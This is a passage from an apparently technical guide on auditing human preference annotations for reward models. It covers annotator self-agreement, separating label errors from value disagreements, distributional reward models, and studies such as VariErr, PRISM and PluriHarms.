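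The 9.2% is not strong evidence of a difference between the groups. Suppose experts and crowdworkers had identical preferences, there were no ties, and every annotator randomly departed from the usual choice 18% of the time. On pairs where both groups were unanimous, they would still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time. To test for a difference, an auditor can repeatedly shuffle the "expert" and "crowdworker" tags among the four annotators on each pair and check whether the real tags produce more reversals than the shuffled ones.

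Jha's other results do suggest that the choice of group matters in practice. Three AI judges each agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. An auditor who reports how well an AI judge agrees with "humans" should therefore say which humans supplied the labels.

Evidence that models can predict individual tastes is still limited. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best general-purpose model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain. A Bradley–Terry reward model fine-tuned for personalisation reached 58% to 61%, while an existing general reward model with seven billion parameters reached 66% to 75%.

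Some apparently stronger results come from simulated users. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) had GPT-4o play people with traits taken from PRISM participants, and collected preferences from 50 of these characters for each pair of responses. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated judgements with those of 530 real people in 52 countries. The simulations roughly reproduced the overall ranking of models, but predicted individual judgements much less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. Simulated users were also far more alike than real ones. A method that clearly distinguishes the tastes of simulated users may therefore do much worse on real annotators.

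### Predicting a distribution of scores

When a dataset has no annotator identities, a reward model can still predict how widely opinions vary. Zhang and colleagues' model predicts the average and variance of a normal distribution of scores for each response, rather than a single score. A difference of less than 0.5 between two responses' scores counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a significant one. Training adjusts the averages and variances so that the predicted share of each label comes close to the share of annotators who chose it.

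Consider two pairs in which the average difference is zero, but opinions vary much more in one than in the other:

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 79% | 21% | Under 0.1% |
| 2.5 | 16% | 29% | 55% |

The pair in the top row is a near-tie, while the pair in the bottom row deeply divides people. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this difference.

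Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well different models identify sharply divided pairs. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair the annotators agreed on, and guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.458 and the new model scored 0.615. On HelpSteer2, a variant that predicts the probability of each point on the five-point scale scored 0.648, which was 0.16 above the ordinary models. The normal-distribution model was just as accurate as the ordinary models at picking the preferred response.

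A score of 0.648 still means ranking the two pairs in the wrong order about a third of the time. That is good enough to choose which pairs in a single-label file should go to more annotators, but not to call a particular pair divisive. Zhang and colleagues used the five-point variant similarly on WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. Among the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive, they found 21 with disputes over whether to comply or refuse and eight that were too vague.

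Strength and tie labels matter because the winner alone can't determine the variances. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The paper adds two labels per response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. For example, with thresholds of 0 and 1, a response that exceeds 0 with 84% probability and 1 with 50% probability must have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. If it exceeds 0 with 69% probability instead, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 2.

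With one small language model trained on MultiPref, the extra threshold labels raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% for an ordinary normal-distribution model to between 78.4% and 82.1%. But on a benchmark of human preferences, accuracy was 56.3% to 58.2% in the reported comparisons, below the 59.3% of a plain Bradley–Terry model. These labels came from other reward models and AI judges, which could explain much of the improvement on RewardBench. The estimated variance also partly reflects those models' scores, so an auditor shouldn't read it as a direct measure of human disagreement.

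Strong preferences are informative but similarly ambiguous. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether the strength of some annotators' preferences in HelpSteer3 predicted another annotator's choice. When the others all favoured the same response, the held-out annotator was more likely to agree with stronger preferences. This could be because the responses differed more in quality or because the judgements were less noisy, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

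Another limitation of a normal distribution is that it has only one peak. If seven people give a response 5 out of 5 and three give it 1, the fitted curve peaks at the average, 3.8, a score that nobody gave. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, avoid this by generating many possible scores for each response. Their model starts each score as random noise and refines it step by step, and the finished scores can form a distribution with any number of peaks. When they compared the model with repeated human annotations, the distributions had more distinct peaks as disagreement grew.

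Peaks are harder to interpret if the training data record only which response was chosen. The researchers then assign the chosen response a target score of 0.5 and the rejected one −0.5. Repeated labels for a near-tie would give the same response both targets, just as a real division between annotators would. An auditor should look for evidence of two opposing groups in models trained on people's actual ratings.

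Even a perfect distribution of labels doesn't show who holds which opinion. Like a single score, it can be the same whether three annotators in ten always choose long answers or all ten choose them 30% of the time. Distinguishing these cases requires labels linked to individual annotators.

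## Asking the same annotator twice

A single label doesn't show whether the same person would choose that response again. When two annotators disagree about a pair, they may have a lasting difference in taste, or one of them may have slipped, guessed or had no opinion. To tell these apart, an auditor can ask the same annotators some of the questions again, since people with a settled view are more likely to repeat their answers.

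Intra-annotator agreement, or self-agreement, is the share of repeated questions on which annotators match their own earlier answers. Researchers rarely report it. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported it.

### Separating wavering from disagreement

Suppose every annotator has a stable view of each pair but departs from it with probability *e*. Two answers from the same person match if both follow the stable view or both depart from it:

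self-agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

Self-agreement of 82% means *e* is 10%, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two different people who share a view also match 82% of the time. Two people with opposite views match only when exactly one of them departs from their own view, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time.

If different annotators agree on only 65% of labels, some of them must hold opposed views. The share of pairings of annotators with opposed views is:

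opposed share = (self-agreement − agreement between annotators) / (2 × self-agreement − 1)

Here that is (0.82 − 0.65)/0.64, or about 27%, averaged over all the questions. Annotators could produce this average by dividing 84 to 16 on every question, or by splitting evenly on about half of the questions and sharing one view on the rest.

Without the repeats, an auditor could not have ruled out either of two extreme explanations for 65% agreement between annotators. All annotators could share one view and each depart from it 23% of the time, or each could always give the same answer when asked again, with 35% of pairings holding opposed views.

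### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that departures are independent, that all annotators depart equally often, and that none of them remember their first answer. If any of these assumptions fails, the formula can indicate opposed views even when all annotators share the same view. In the first and last rows below, *e* is otherwise 10%.

| What happens | Self-agreement | Agreement between annotators | Apparent opposed share |
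|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators remember a third of their first answers and repeat them | 88% | 82% | 8% |
| Seven annotators never waver and three flip coins | 85% | 73% | 17% |
| On a tenth of the pairs, annotators take whichever response comes first | 84% | 79% | 7% |

The last row assumes that each annotator sees the responses in their own random order, and in the same order on the repeat. A habit of choosing by position then looks like a stable preference. Swapping the order on some repeats exposes the habit, and a longer delay reduces the effect of memory. To deal with annotators who choose at random, the auditor should calculate each person's self-agreement and set aside anyone close to 50% before comparing people with each other.

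Differences in difficulty between pairs do less harm. Suppose annotators all give the same answer on half of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Self-agreement and agreement between annotators are both 75%, so the formula correctly gives no opposed views. But it estimates *e* at 15%, when people depart from the usual answer 25% of the time.

If annotators' standards drift between rounds, self-agreement falls and the calculation underestimates the opposed share, which hides real disagreement. The calculation also can't detect mistakes that everyone makes, such as trusting a false answer stated confidently, because they raise both self-agreement and agreement between annotators.

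### How consistent people are

*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) asked people to label 96 texts as hateful or not, then label them again two to eight weeks later. It reports results for the 22 people who passed every attention check. *Consistency is Key* had 16 crowdworkers repeat four tasks after two weeks. Two of those tasks had only two possible answers, so the formula applies to them too.

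| Task | Self-agreement | Agreement between annotators | Estimated *e* | Estimated opposed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this text hateful? | 74.5% | 64.2% | 15% | 21% |
| Is this text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% | 15% | 12.5% |
| Does this word refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% | 11% | 7% |

Annotators changing their own answers accounts for most of the disagreement in all three. On the hateful texts, annotators disagreed with each other 35.8% of the time, but they would have disagreed 25.5% of the time even if they had all shared one view. Language doesn't explain the changed answers. Half of the repeats switched between German and English, but annotators agreed with themselves slightly less often when the language stayed the same. The majority vote was more consistent than individual annotators, and matched the earlier majority vote on 88.4% of texts.

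One of the 22 annotators matched their own earlier answers only 20% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance, so they can't have been answering at random. They may have called almost everything hateful in one round and only the most blatant texts hateful in the other. They would still have passed attention checks made up of clearly hateful examples.

None of these tasks involved comparing AI responses, and self-agreement depends heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single expert marked up the grammar of medieval Latin and was over 99% consistent across rounds weeks or months apart. The rules were strict and the repeated phrases formulaic, which makes consistency easy.

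Very high self-agreement on a matter of judgement can be suspicious. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment, then repeat the task months later. The expert divided the texts in similar places but often changed the labels. Shvets suggests that supposedly human labels without such changes may come from an AI model. The study had only one human reader, so very high self-agreement is a reason to look more closely at an annotator but doesn't prove cheating.

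The formula works best on whole datasets or large groups of pairs. *Consistency is Key* proposes using both kinds of agreement to classify individual items. An item would count as subjective if annotators were consistent with themselves but often disagreed with each other. When two researchers classified the items by reading them, their classifications didn't match the agreement scores. The researchers also often disagreed with each other, so the test is weak evidence of whether they or the scores were wrong.

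### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Survey researchers have studied unstable answers since the 1960s. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question correlated weakly over time. He concluded that some of these answers were non-attitudes. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results a great deal, because some people without an opinion will choose it.

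A constructed preference is based on real considerations, but the person combines them while answering. People respond differently to a treatment with a 90% survival rate than to one with a 10% death rate, although the two are the same. They may also choose A over B and then give B the higher score. An annotator judging a neutral answer about a controversial celebrity might consider it balanced one day and evasive another.

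A non-attitude has an *e* of 50% in the formula, unless the annotator has a habit such as clicking the first response. A constructed preference can be perfectly repeatable as long as the wording and order stay the same, and it may also be worth training on. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, but object to treating this the same way as having no preference.

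### Designing the repeats

Because different kinds of instability respond to different changes, an auditor needs more than one kind of repeat.

| Repeat | What changes | What low self-agreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat after a delay | Only the time | Slips, near-ties, non-attitudes or a change of mind |
| Same pair in swapped order | Time and position | Choosing by position, if agreement is lower than on exact repeats |
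| Reworded equivalent | Time and wording | A preference that depends on wording, if agreement is lower than on exact repeats |

Exact repeats are the baseline for swapped and reworded ones. If annotators match their earlier choices on 84% of exact repeats and 74% of swapped ones, position determines about 10% of their choices. If they match on 75% of reworded pairs, the rewording explains nine points of the 25% mismatch, and ordinary inconsistency explains the other 16.

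A reworded question must keep the same meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues would accept replacing "Is this response helpful?" with "Does this response assist the user effectively?", but not changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete", which adds a second criterion. Reworded repeats still won't catch an annotator who consistently misreads "helpful".

Two weeks is a reasonable delay before asking an annotator the same question again. *Consistency is Key* cites one study in which self-agreement fell steadily over intervals of one week, two weeks and a month, and another in which it fell over intervals ranging from minutes to days. The hate-speech study found no clear further decline between two and eight weeks, though it had little data on the longer gaps. Waiting also means that some annotators drop out. Of the 30 crowdworkers who began the tasks in *Consistency is Key*, only 16 finished both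 rounds of all four tasks. If a second session is impossible, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat.

For routine work, they suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. On a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 budget. They suggest 15% to 25% extra for important datasets that also need reworded items, and 50% or more for research on annotation itself. They offer these figures as starting points and haven't tested which level is enough.

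When annotators contribute few labels, the percentage can give fewer repeats than the minimum. Repeating 5% to 8% of labels would give 11 to 18 repeats per person at MultiPref's average of 225 labels, but only four to six at HelpSteer2's average of 75. Reaching 20 repeats per person in HelpSteer2 would take more than a quarter of each person's labels, so it would make more sense to pool the repeats across annotators than to judge each one individually.

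Even 20 repeats give only a rough measure of one annotator's consistency. If the auditor requires at least 14 matches, about 6% of annotators who answer at random will pass, and about 5% of those with a true self-agreement of 82% will fail. Pooling repeats across annotators gives a more precise estimate. With 500 repeats, self-agreement of 82% has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the opposed share in the first example would be between 24% and 29%. With 100 repeats, that share would be between 19% and 31%. The auditor should choose the repeated pairs at random, because using only clear-cut ones would make everyone look consistent.

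### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to pair prompts with similar meanings that the same person had scored. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

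These rates are hard to interpret. For PRISM, the paper's appendix gives a rate of 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, but from 43,933 matches instead of 683. The larger set probably matches prompts without matching the answers. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), PRISM participants scored up to four answers to each opening prompt, from models drawn at random. Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 comparisons between answers to the same opening prompt, close to the size of the larger set. Good and bad answers to the same prompt should get different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of matches, a figure that may have the same problem.

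The PluriHarms matches come from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of these pairs equivalent and four meaningfully different. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, while its match asked what personal details the school keeps. By the definitions in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies differed in the direction the researchers expected, so they aren't evidence of instability.

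The three equivalent pairs are a better test. People's two scores differed by more than 15 points about 29% of the time, and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. Large differences were more common for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems (24%) than for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs (5%). One person scored the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. On average, people scored the first wording 15 points higher, which suggests that wording affected the ratings. But PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so it's impossible to tell how much of the remaining variation would have occurred with identical wording. The researchers also acknowledge that one person decided which prompts were equivalent, and that others might disagree.

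### The 44 exact repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 inconsistent PRISM matches with the same prompt, response and model. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, averaging 35. The researchers classified each case by reading it.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
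| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

The percentages apply only to large inconsistencies. Kirk and colleagues looked at PRISM participants who had scored identical text more than once, without selecting for large differences. In the 44 cases they found, the median difference was one point and three-quarters of the differences were 6.25 points or less, so most people who scored the same text twice were nearly consistent.

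Those duplicates usually arose because two models gave the same answer to one prompt, so the participant scored both at about the same time. If many of Ghafouri and colleagues' cases arose in a similar way, they are better evidence of careless scoring than of opinions changing over time. In four of the nine PRISM examples the paper describes, one score is exactly 50, possibly because the participant left the slider in the middle.

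The classification also relies on Ghafouri and colleagues' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They thought this implausible for greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores, and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

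### Inconsistency and harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts as more harmful by an average of 13.2 points out of 100. The correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65. They conclude that inconsistency biases the combined ratings towards permissiveness.

This analysis measured how much each person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, relative to a random selection of that person's ratings. It didn't use repeated or equivalent prompts. Someone who rates every self-harm prompt at 100 and harmless topics near zero will look consistent, while someone who rates dangerous self-harm prompts at 100 and borderline ones at 20 will look inconsistent, even if they would repeat every rating exactly. The second person also has a lower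 average, so the correlation could arise without anyone changing their ratings.

The researchers report that removing the inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five annotators at random and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changed verdicts would be 11%, not 18.6%. The 18.6% may come from a smaller set of prompts, or from adding the two counts (28 of 150 is 18.7%).

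Some verdicts would flip after any change that favours stricter annotators. A useful comparison would be to remove equally strict but more consistent annotators instead, and count the flips again. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way would improve a reward model.

### Swapping people's choices

Wu's experiment with AI judges, described earlier, had a human counterpart. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some of their choices, a new page showed the response they had selected and asked why it was better. For four of the 20 pairs, the page instead showed the rejected response under a heading that called it their choice. The crowdworkers didn't object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

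In the original experiment of this kind, people chose between photographs of faces and missed about as many swaps. People noticed more of the swaps, between a third and a half, when the swapped answers were about their own moral and political attitudes.

It is tempting to conclude that the crowdworkers had no real preferences, but their written reasons suggest otherwise for many of them.

| What the written reason matched | Swaps |
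|---|---|
| The response the person had actually chosen | 69 |
| The response they had rejected | 42 |
| Neither in particular, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 |
| The person noticed the swap | 18 |

In 69 cases, people didn't report the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice. They may have remembered what they liked without checking the text on the page. Others may have assumed that they had clicked the wrong button, or decided not to complain. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. The page also showed only one response, so people had to compare it with their memory of two unfamiliar texts. They could have preferred one response and still not noticed that the page showed the other.

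The 42 cases in which people defended the response they had rejected are more troubling. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. So a plausible reason is weak evidence that an annotator holds the recorded preference. (AI models classified the reasons, with some manual checking, so the exact counts are uncertain.) An auditor who collects reasons should ask for them while both responses are still visible.

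The experiment also doesn't show that 91% of labels are unreliable, because the software recorded each choice before the swap, and ordinary annotation software doesn't swap responses. To test whether the choices were stable, Wu would have had to show people the same pairs again, which the paper leaves to future work. The repeats should use pairs that weren't swapped, because in earlier experiments with faces the false feedback influenced people's later choices.

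Wu's participants agreed with HH-RLHF's original labels on 56.1% of pairs. If they and the original crowdworkers shared the same views and were equally careful, each person's answers would have contradicted those views about 33% of the time, and each would give the same answer again on only 56% of repeated pairs. If everyone instead gave the same answer every time they saw a pair, the participants and crowdworkers would hold opposing views on 44% of the pairs.

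## Deciding whether an inconsistency is an error or a difference in values

Repeating a question shows whether a label is stable, but a stable label can still be wrong. An annotator may consistently choose the same response because they believe a false claim in it or misunderstood the instructions. To tell these errors from a lasting difference in taste or values, an auditor has to find out why the annotator chose that response.

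### Five questions about a label

1. Does the annotator repeat the label? If the choice changes on a repeat of the kind described in the previous section, the label may be a slip, a near-tie or a passing opinion.
2. Can the annotator give a reason that fits the responses? A reason that describes something neither response contains suggests a misreading.
3. Do people with the same view judge similar pairs alike? A real taste should show up in the annotator's other choices, and usually in some other people's too.
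4. Does the pair turn on fact, or on taste and values? If it turns on fact, the auditor can check which response is right.
5. Did everyone read the criterion the same way? The auditor asks each annotator to describe, in their own words, what they were judging.

The order saves work, because there is little point in interpreting a preference until there is evidence that the annotator has one.

A single repeated label is weak evidence, because an annotator with the 82% self-agreement of the earlier example is only 1.6 times as likely to repeat a label as someone who guesses. The reasons annotators give can also mislead. Some of Wu's participants defended responses they had rejected, and the reasons people gave after an unnoticed swap were similar in length and timing to their genuine ones. Labels on several similar pairs give stronger evidence. For example, an annotator who guesses has only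 about a 1 in 800 chance of picking the shorter answer in 17 or more of 20 pairs.

An auditor can separate fact from taste by asking whether a correction would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. The annotation guidelines in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) use this test. Fixing a factual error, a logical flaw, a safety issue or a crucial omission passes, while "Make it shorter" counts as a personal preference. The test works less well for safety, because people disagree about which answers are unsafe.

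### Three pairs

The pairs below appeared earlier, but the annotators' answers are invented to show how the questions work.

| | Moving an appointment to 10 AM | Gold or silver necklace | Game about overthrowing the US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label in question | One annotator chose the response that said 2 PM | One annotator chose 53 words over 356 | Four of ten annotators chose a refusal |
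| Repeated? | No | Yes | Yes, by all ten |
| Reason | "I misread the time" | "I can decide faster" | "It could encourage violence", against "It's only a game" |
| Similar pairs | Usually picks the correct time | Picks the short answer in 17 of 20 | The same four refuse other violent political fiction |
| Fact or taste? | Fact | Taste | Mostly values |
| Same reading of the criterion? | Yes | Yes | No: two of the four were applying what they took to be company policy |
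| Conclusion | Label error | Difference in taste | Unclear question for two people, difference in values among the rest |

Different details would change these conclusions. If the annotator had chosen 2 PM again because that response sounded friendlier, the preference would be sincere, but the label would be correct only if the question was "Which is friendlier?" and not "Which response is more helpful?" If the annotator in the necklace example had picked the short answer in only 11 of 20 similar pairs, the auditor would have no good evidence of a preference for short answers.

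The disagreement over the refusal pair has no single explanation. Two annotators applied company policy, so the auditor should ask for their own views before counting them on either side. The annotators may also disagree about facts, such as whether the game would help anyone plan real violence. The balance of opinion depends on who the annotators are. PluriHarms (Li et al.) found that people with more exposure to online toxicity tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to rate them as less harmful.

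### VariErr: asking annotators to judge their own reasons

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate errors from legitimate disagreement by having annotators label 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, explain their labels, and later review the explanations. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether a statement follows from a short text (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

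Four annotators, mostly master's students in computational linguistics, could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it endorsed their own explanation.

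In one item, the text says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement says that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the text gives no maximum price, and they stood by that choice. One chose entailment and another chose contradiction, and both later rejected their own explanations. Two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation for contradiction, but the label counted as an error because the annotator who chose it had rejected that explanation.

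| | Before review | Endorsed by their authors | Endorsed by at least two of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels, summed over the 500 items | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels (14.7%) were errors. Many items still had several valid labels after the errors were gone, so the original disagreement was a mixture of mistakes and defensible readings. (The paper also counts 188 items with self-identified errors. Since 129 wrong labels can't affect 188 items, that figure probably includes every item with a rejected explanation.)

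The researchers then tested how well different methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious.

| Ranking method | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| Datamaps: labels that a model finds improbable throughout training | 24 |
| Labels that the fewest of 100 crowdworkers had chosen | 35 |
| Labels that the fewest of the four annotators had chosen | 42 |
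| GPT-4, after reading the explanations | 46 |
| Labels whose explanations the other annotators approved least | 47 |

Datamaps, which works much like the detectors described earlier, did only a little better than chance. GPT-4 nearly matched the human reviewers, perhaps because it could read the explanations. But at least 43 of its 54 false alarms came from items with several valid labels, so it often flagged legitimate variation as error. Newer models may do better. The best overall ranking came from sorting labels by how many of the four annotators chose them and using Datamaps to break ties.

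Withdrawn labels can still represent what other people think. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) trained two small models to predict how 100 crowdworkers' labels would split on other items. Removing the labels that VariErr's annotators had withdrawn made the predictions worse. Removing labels that AI models had flagged made the small models better at naming the right labels but usually worse at predicting the exact split. The training method gave equal weight to every remaining label, so the predictions may have worsened partly because removing labels made the training examples more one-sided.

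Chew, Eckman and colleagues (*From Ground Truth to Measurement*, 2026) used the same data to examine whether the annotators were aiming at one shared truth. They modelled the chance that a reviewer would accept an explanation and estimated how much each source contributed to its variation. The variance was 1.16 between reviewers, 0.94 between items, 0.23 between pairings of author and reviewer, and 0.02 between authors. They conclude that individual interpretations describe the task better than a single truth.

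The figures support that conclusion only weakly. Reviewers may have varied only because some were stricter than others, and the pairings include people reviewing their own explanations. Chew and colleagues also warn that two annotators may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or the same training. Their more informative result is that the odds of an annotator departing from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items, but annotators were no more likely to reject their own explanations on those items.

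VariErr also shows why it helps to look at many items. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a classifier to identify which of the dataset's four annotators had supplied a label and explanation. It was right 57% of the time from one example and 96% from an average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of this accuracy comes from differences in writing style rather than judgement.

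### What carries over to preference data

An auditor can copy VariErr's basic design by collecting a reason with each label, waiting a month, then hiding the annotators' names and letting them withdraw their own choices. Weber-Genzel and colleagues expect the method to work for other tasks but didn't test it on any.

The main difficulty is that reasons for preferences are harder to check than explanations of inferences. An annotator who explains an inference can compare the explanation with the text and find that it doesn't fit. But a reason like "I like shorter answers" is hard to refute, and an annotator who clicked at random could write it and approve it a month later. The auditor should therefore ask for a reason that refers to something specific in the responses.

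The auditor should also ask the original annotator, "Would you still choose this response?" Asking only whether the reason for a choice makes sense would measure how reasonable people find the choice, and someone can agree that brevity is a sensible reason to choose response B but still prefer A.

VariErr's 14.7% error rate doesn't carry over to preference datasets, because its task is different and its items were deliberately chosen for being contested. Its annotation time is a better guide for planning an audit. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes of work per item across all annotators. Long AI responses would take longer to read, so the method suits a sample of disputed pairs better than a whole dataset.

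### When "helpful" means different things

Suppose a user writes that they have failed an exam, and one response offers a study plan while the other offers sympathy. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative picks the plan, and one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive picks the sympathy. Each would make the same choice a month later, give a sensible reason for it and judge similar pairs the same way.

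Psychologists use the term measurement non-invariance when the same question measures different things in different people. Repeating questions can't detect this, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understood the criterion, or testing for differential item functioning. That test compares people from different groups who give similar answers overall, and looks for questions the groups still answer differently.

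A simpler check is to ask separately which response is more informative and which is more comforting. If both annotators pick the study plan for the first and the sympathy for the second, they agree about the responses, and their disagreement came from the word "helpful". A personalised reward model would have learned instead that the second annotator values comfort over information, and might then favour sympathy when that person wanted a study plan.

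The auditor should then ask which response the assistant ought to give. If the annotators still disagree, they value comfort and information differently. Those values may also have shaped how they read "helpful", so a clearer question won't always remove the disagreement. The instructions also shouldn't become so detailed that annotators agree only by following a rule that users don't share, as happened in the television study that Kraus and Kroll describe.

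Annotators can also differ about whose opinion they should give. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that OpenAI told annotators for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could take that as a request for their own view, the company's policy or the community's standards. Coyne suggests such instructions may partly explain why agreement between annotators is often low.

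### How a merged label settles a value conflict

Splitting a criterion doesn't help if the developer later merges the answers without recording how. Suppose two responses receive these ratings out of 5:

| | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Plain average | Average with honesty and truthfulness counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4.00 | 3.67 |
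| Response B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.75 | 3.83 |

Response A wins on the plain average of the ratings, but response B wins if honesty and truthfulness count double. The published label therefore depends on the weights, even when nobody's ratings change. A file that records only "chosen" and "rejected" doesn't show which weights were used, so an auditor may mistake a disagreement with those weights for a label error.

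*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) looked for such a hidden decision in UltraFeedback by re-scoring 500 random pairs. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the merged labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but the safety-only component of one of those models agreed on 45.2%. The paper argues that the labels reflect a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, not a universal standard of quality.

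The result is good evidence that UltraFeedback's labels are a poor guide to which response is safer, but weaker evidence that they systematically favour unsafe responses. The 95% margin of error on 45.2% is about 4.4 points, so the true figure could be just under 50%, and many of the random pairs may not involve safety. UltraFeedback's four ratings don't include safety, so the value choice here began with the choice of qualities for GPT-4 to rate. An auditor should check which qualities a dataset leaves out as well as how it combines the ones it includes.

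### Noise, information or no preference at all

Treating disagreement as noise is reasonable when a pair has a right answer. If five annotators are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 90% of the time. On questions of taste, averaging can also cancel out slips and passing moods. More elaborate models could account for careless annotators and difficult pairs, and Ghafouri and colleagues consider this the best reply to their own criticism of current practice. But averaging recovers the truth only if there is one and most people tend towards it. If seven annotators prefer short answers and three prefer long ones, collecting more votes will only measure the majority's taste more precisely.

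Xu, Santosh and Plank argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that datasets should preserve disagreement as an end in itself (the meaning of *Selbstzweck*). If the only reason to keep minority views were that they improve a model, a developer could delete them whenever doing so raised a benchmark score. Preserving these views doesn't rule out a single decision. Courts issue one binding judgment and still publish the dissents, and the paper suggests that AI systems could record competing views in a similar way.

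This argument applies to sincere disagreement, and the paper accepts that careless labels are a separate problem. Citing Zhang and colleagues, it also says that annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the disputed cases in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but as explained earlier, their study can't show how many labels were mistakes. Kraus and Kroll object to keeping every label, because even highly subjective tasks produce some errors.

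Ghafouri and colleagues argue that both approaches wrongly assume annotators always have preferences. A developer can't sensibly average or preserve preferences that don't exist, and a personalised model of someone who answers at random will learn only their random choices. They also argue that a better noise model wouldn't solve the problem, because non-attitudes and constructed preferences need different treatment. Their evidence that non-attitudes are common in preference data is thin, as the repeated PRISM scores showed, and they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

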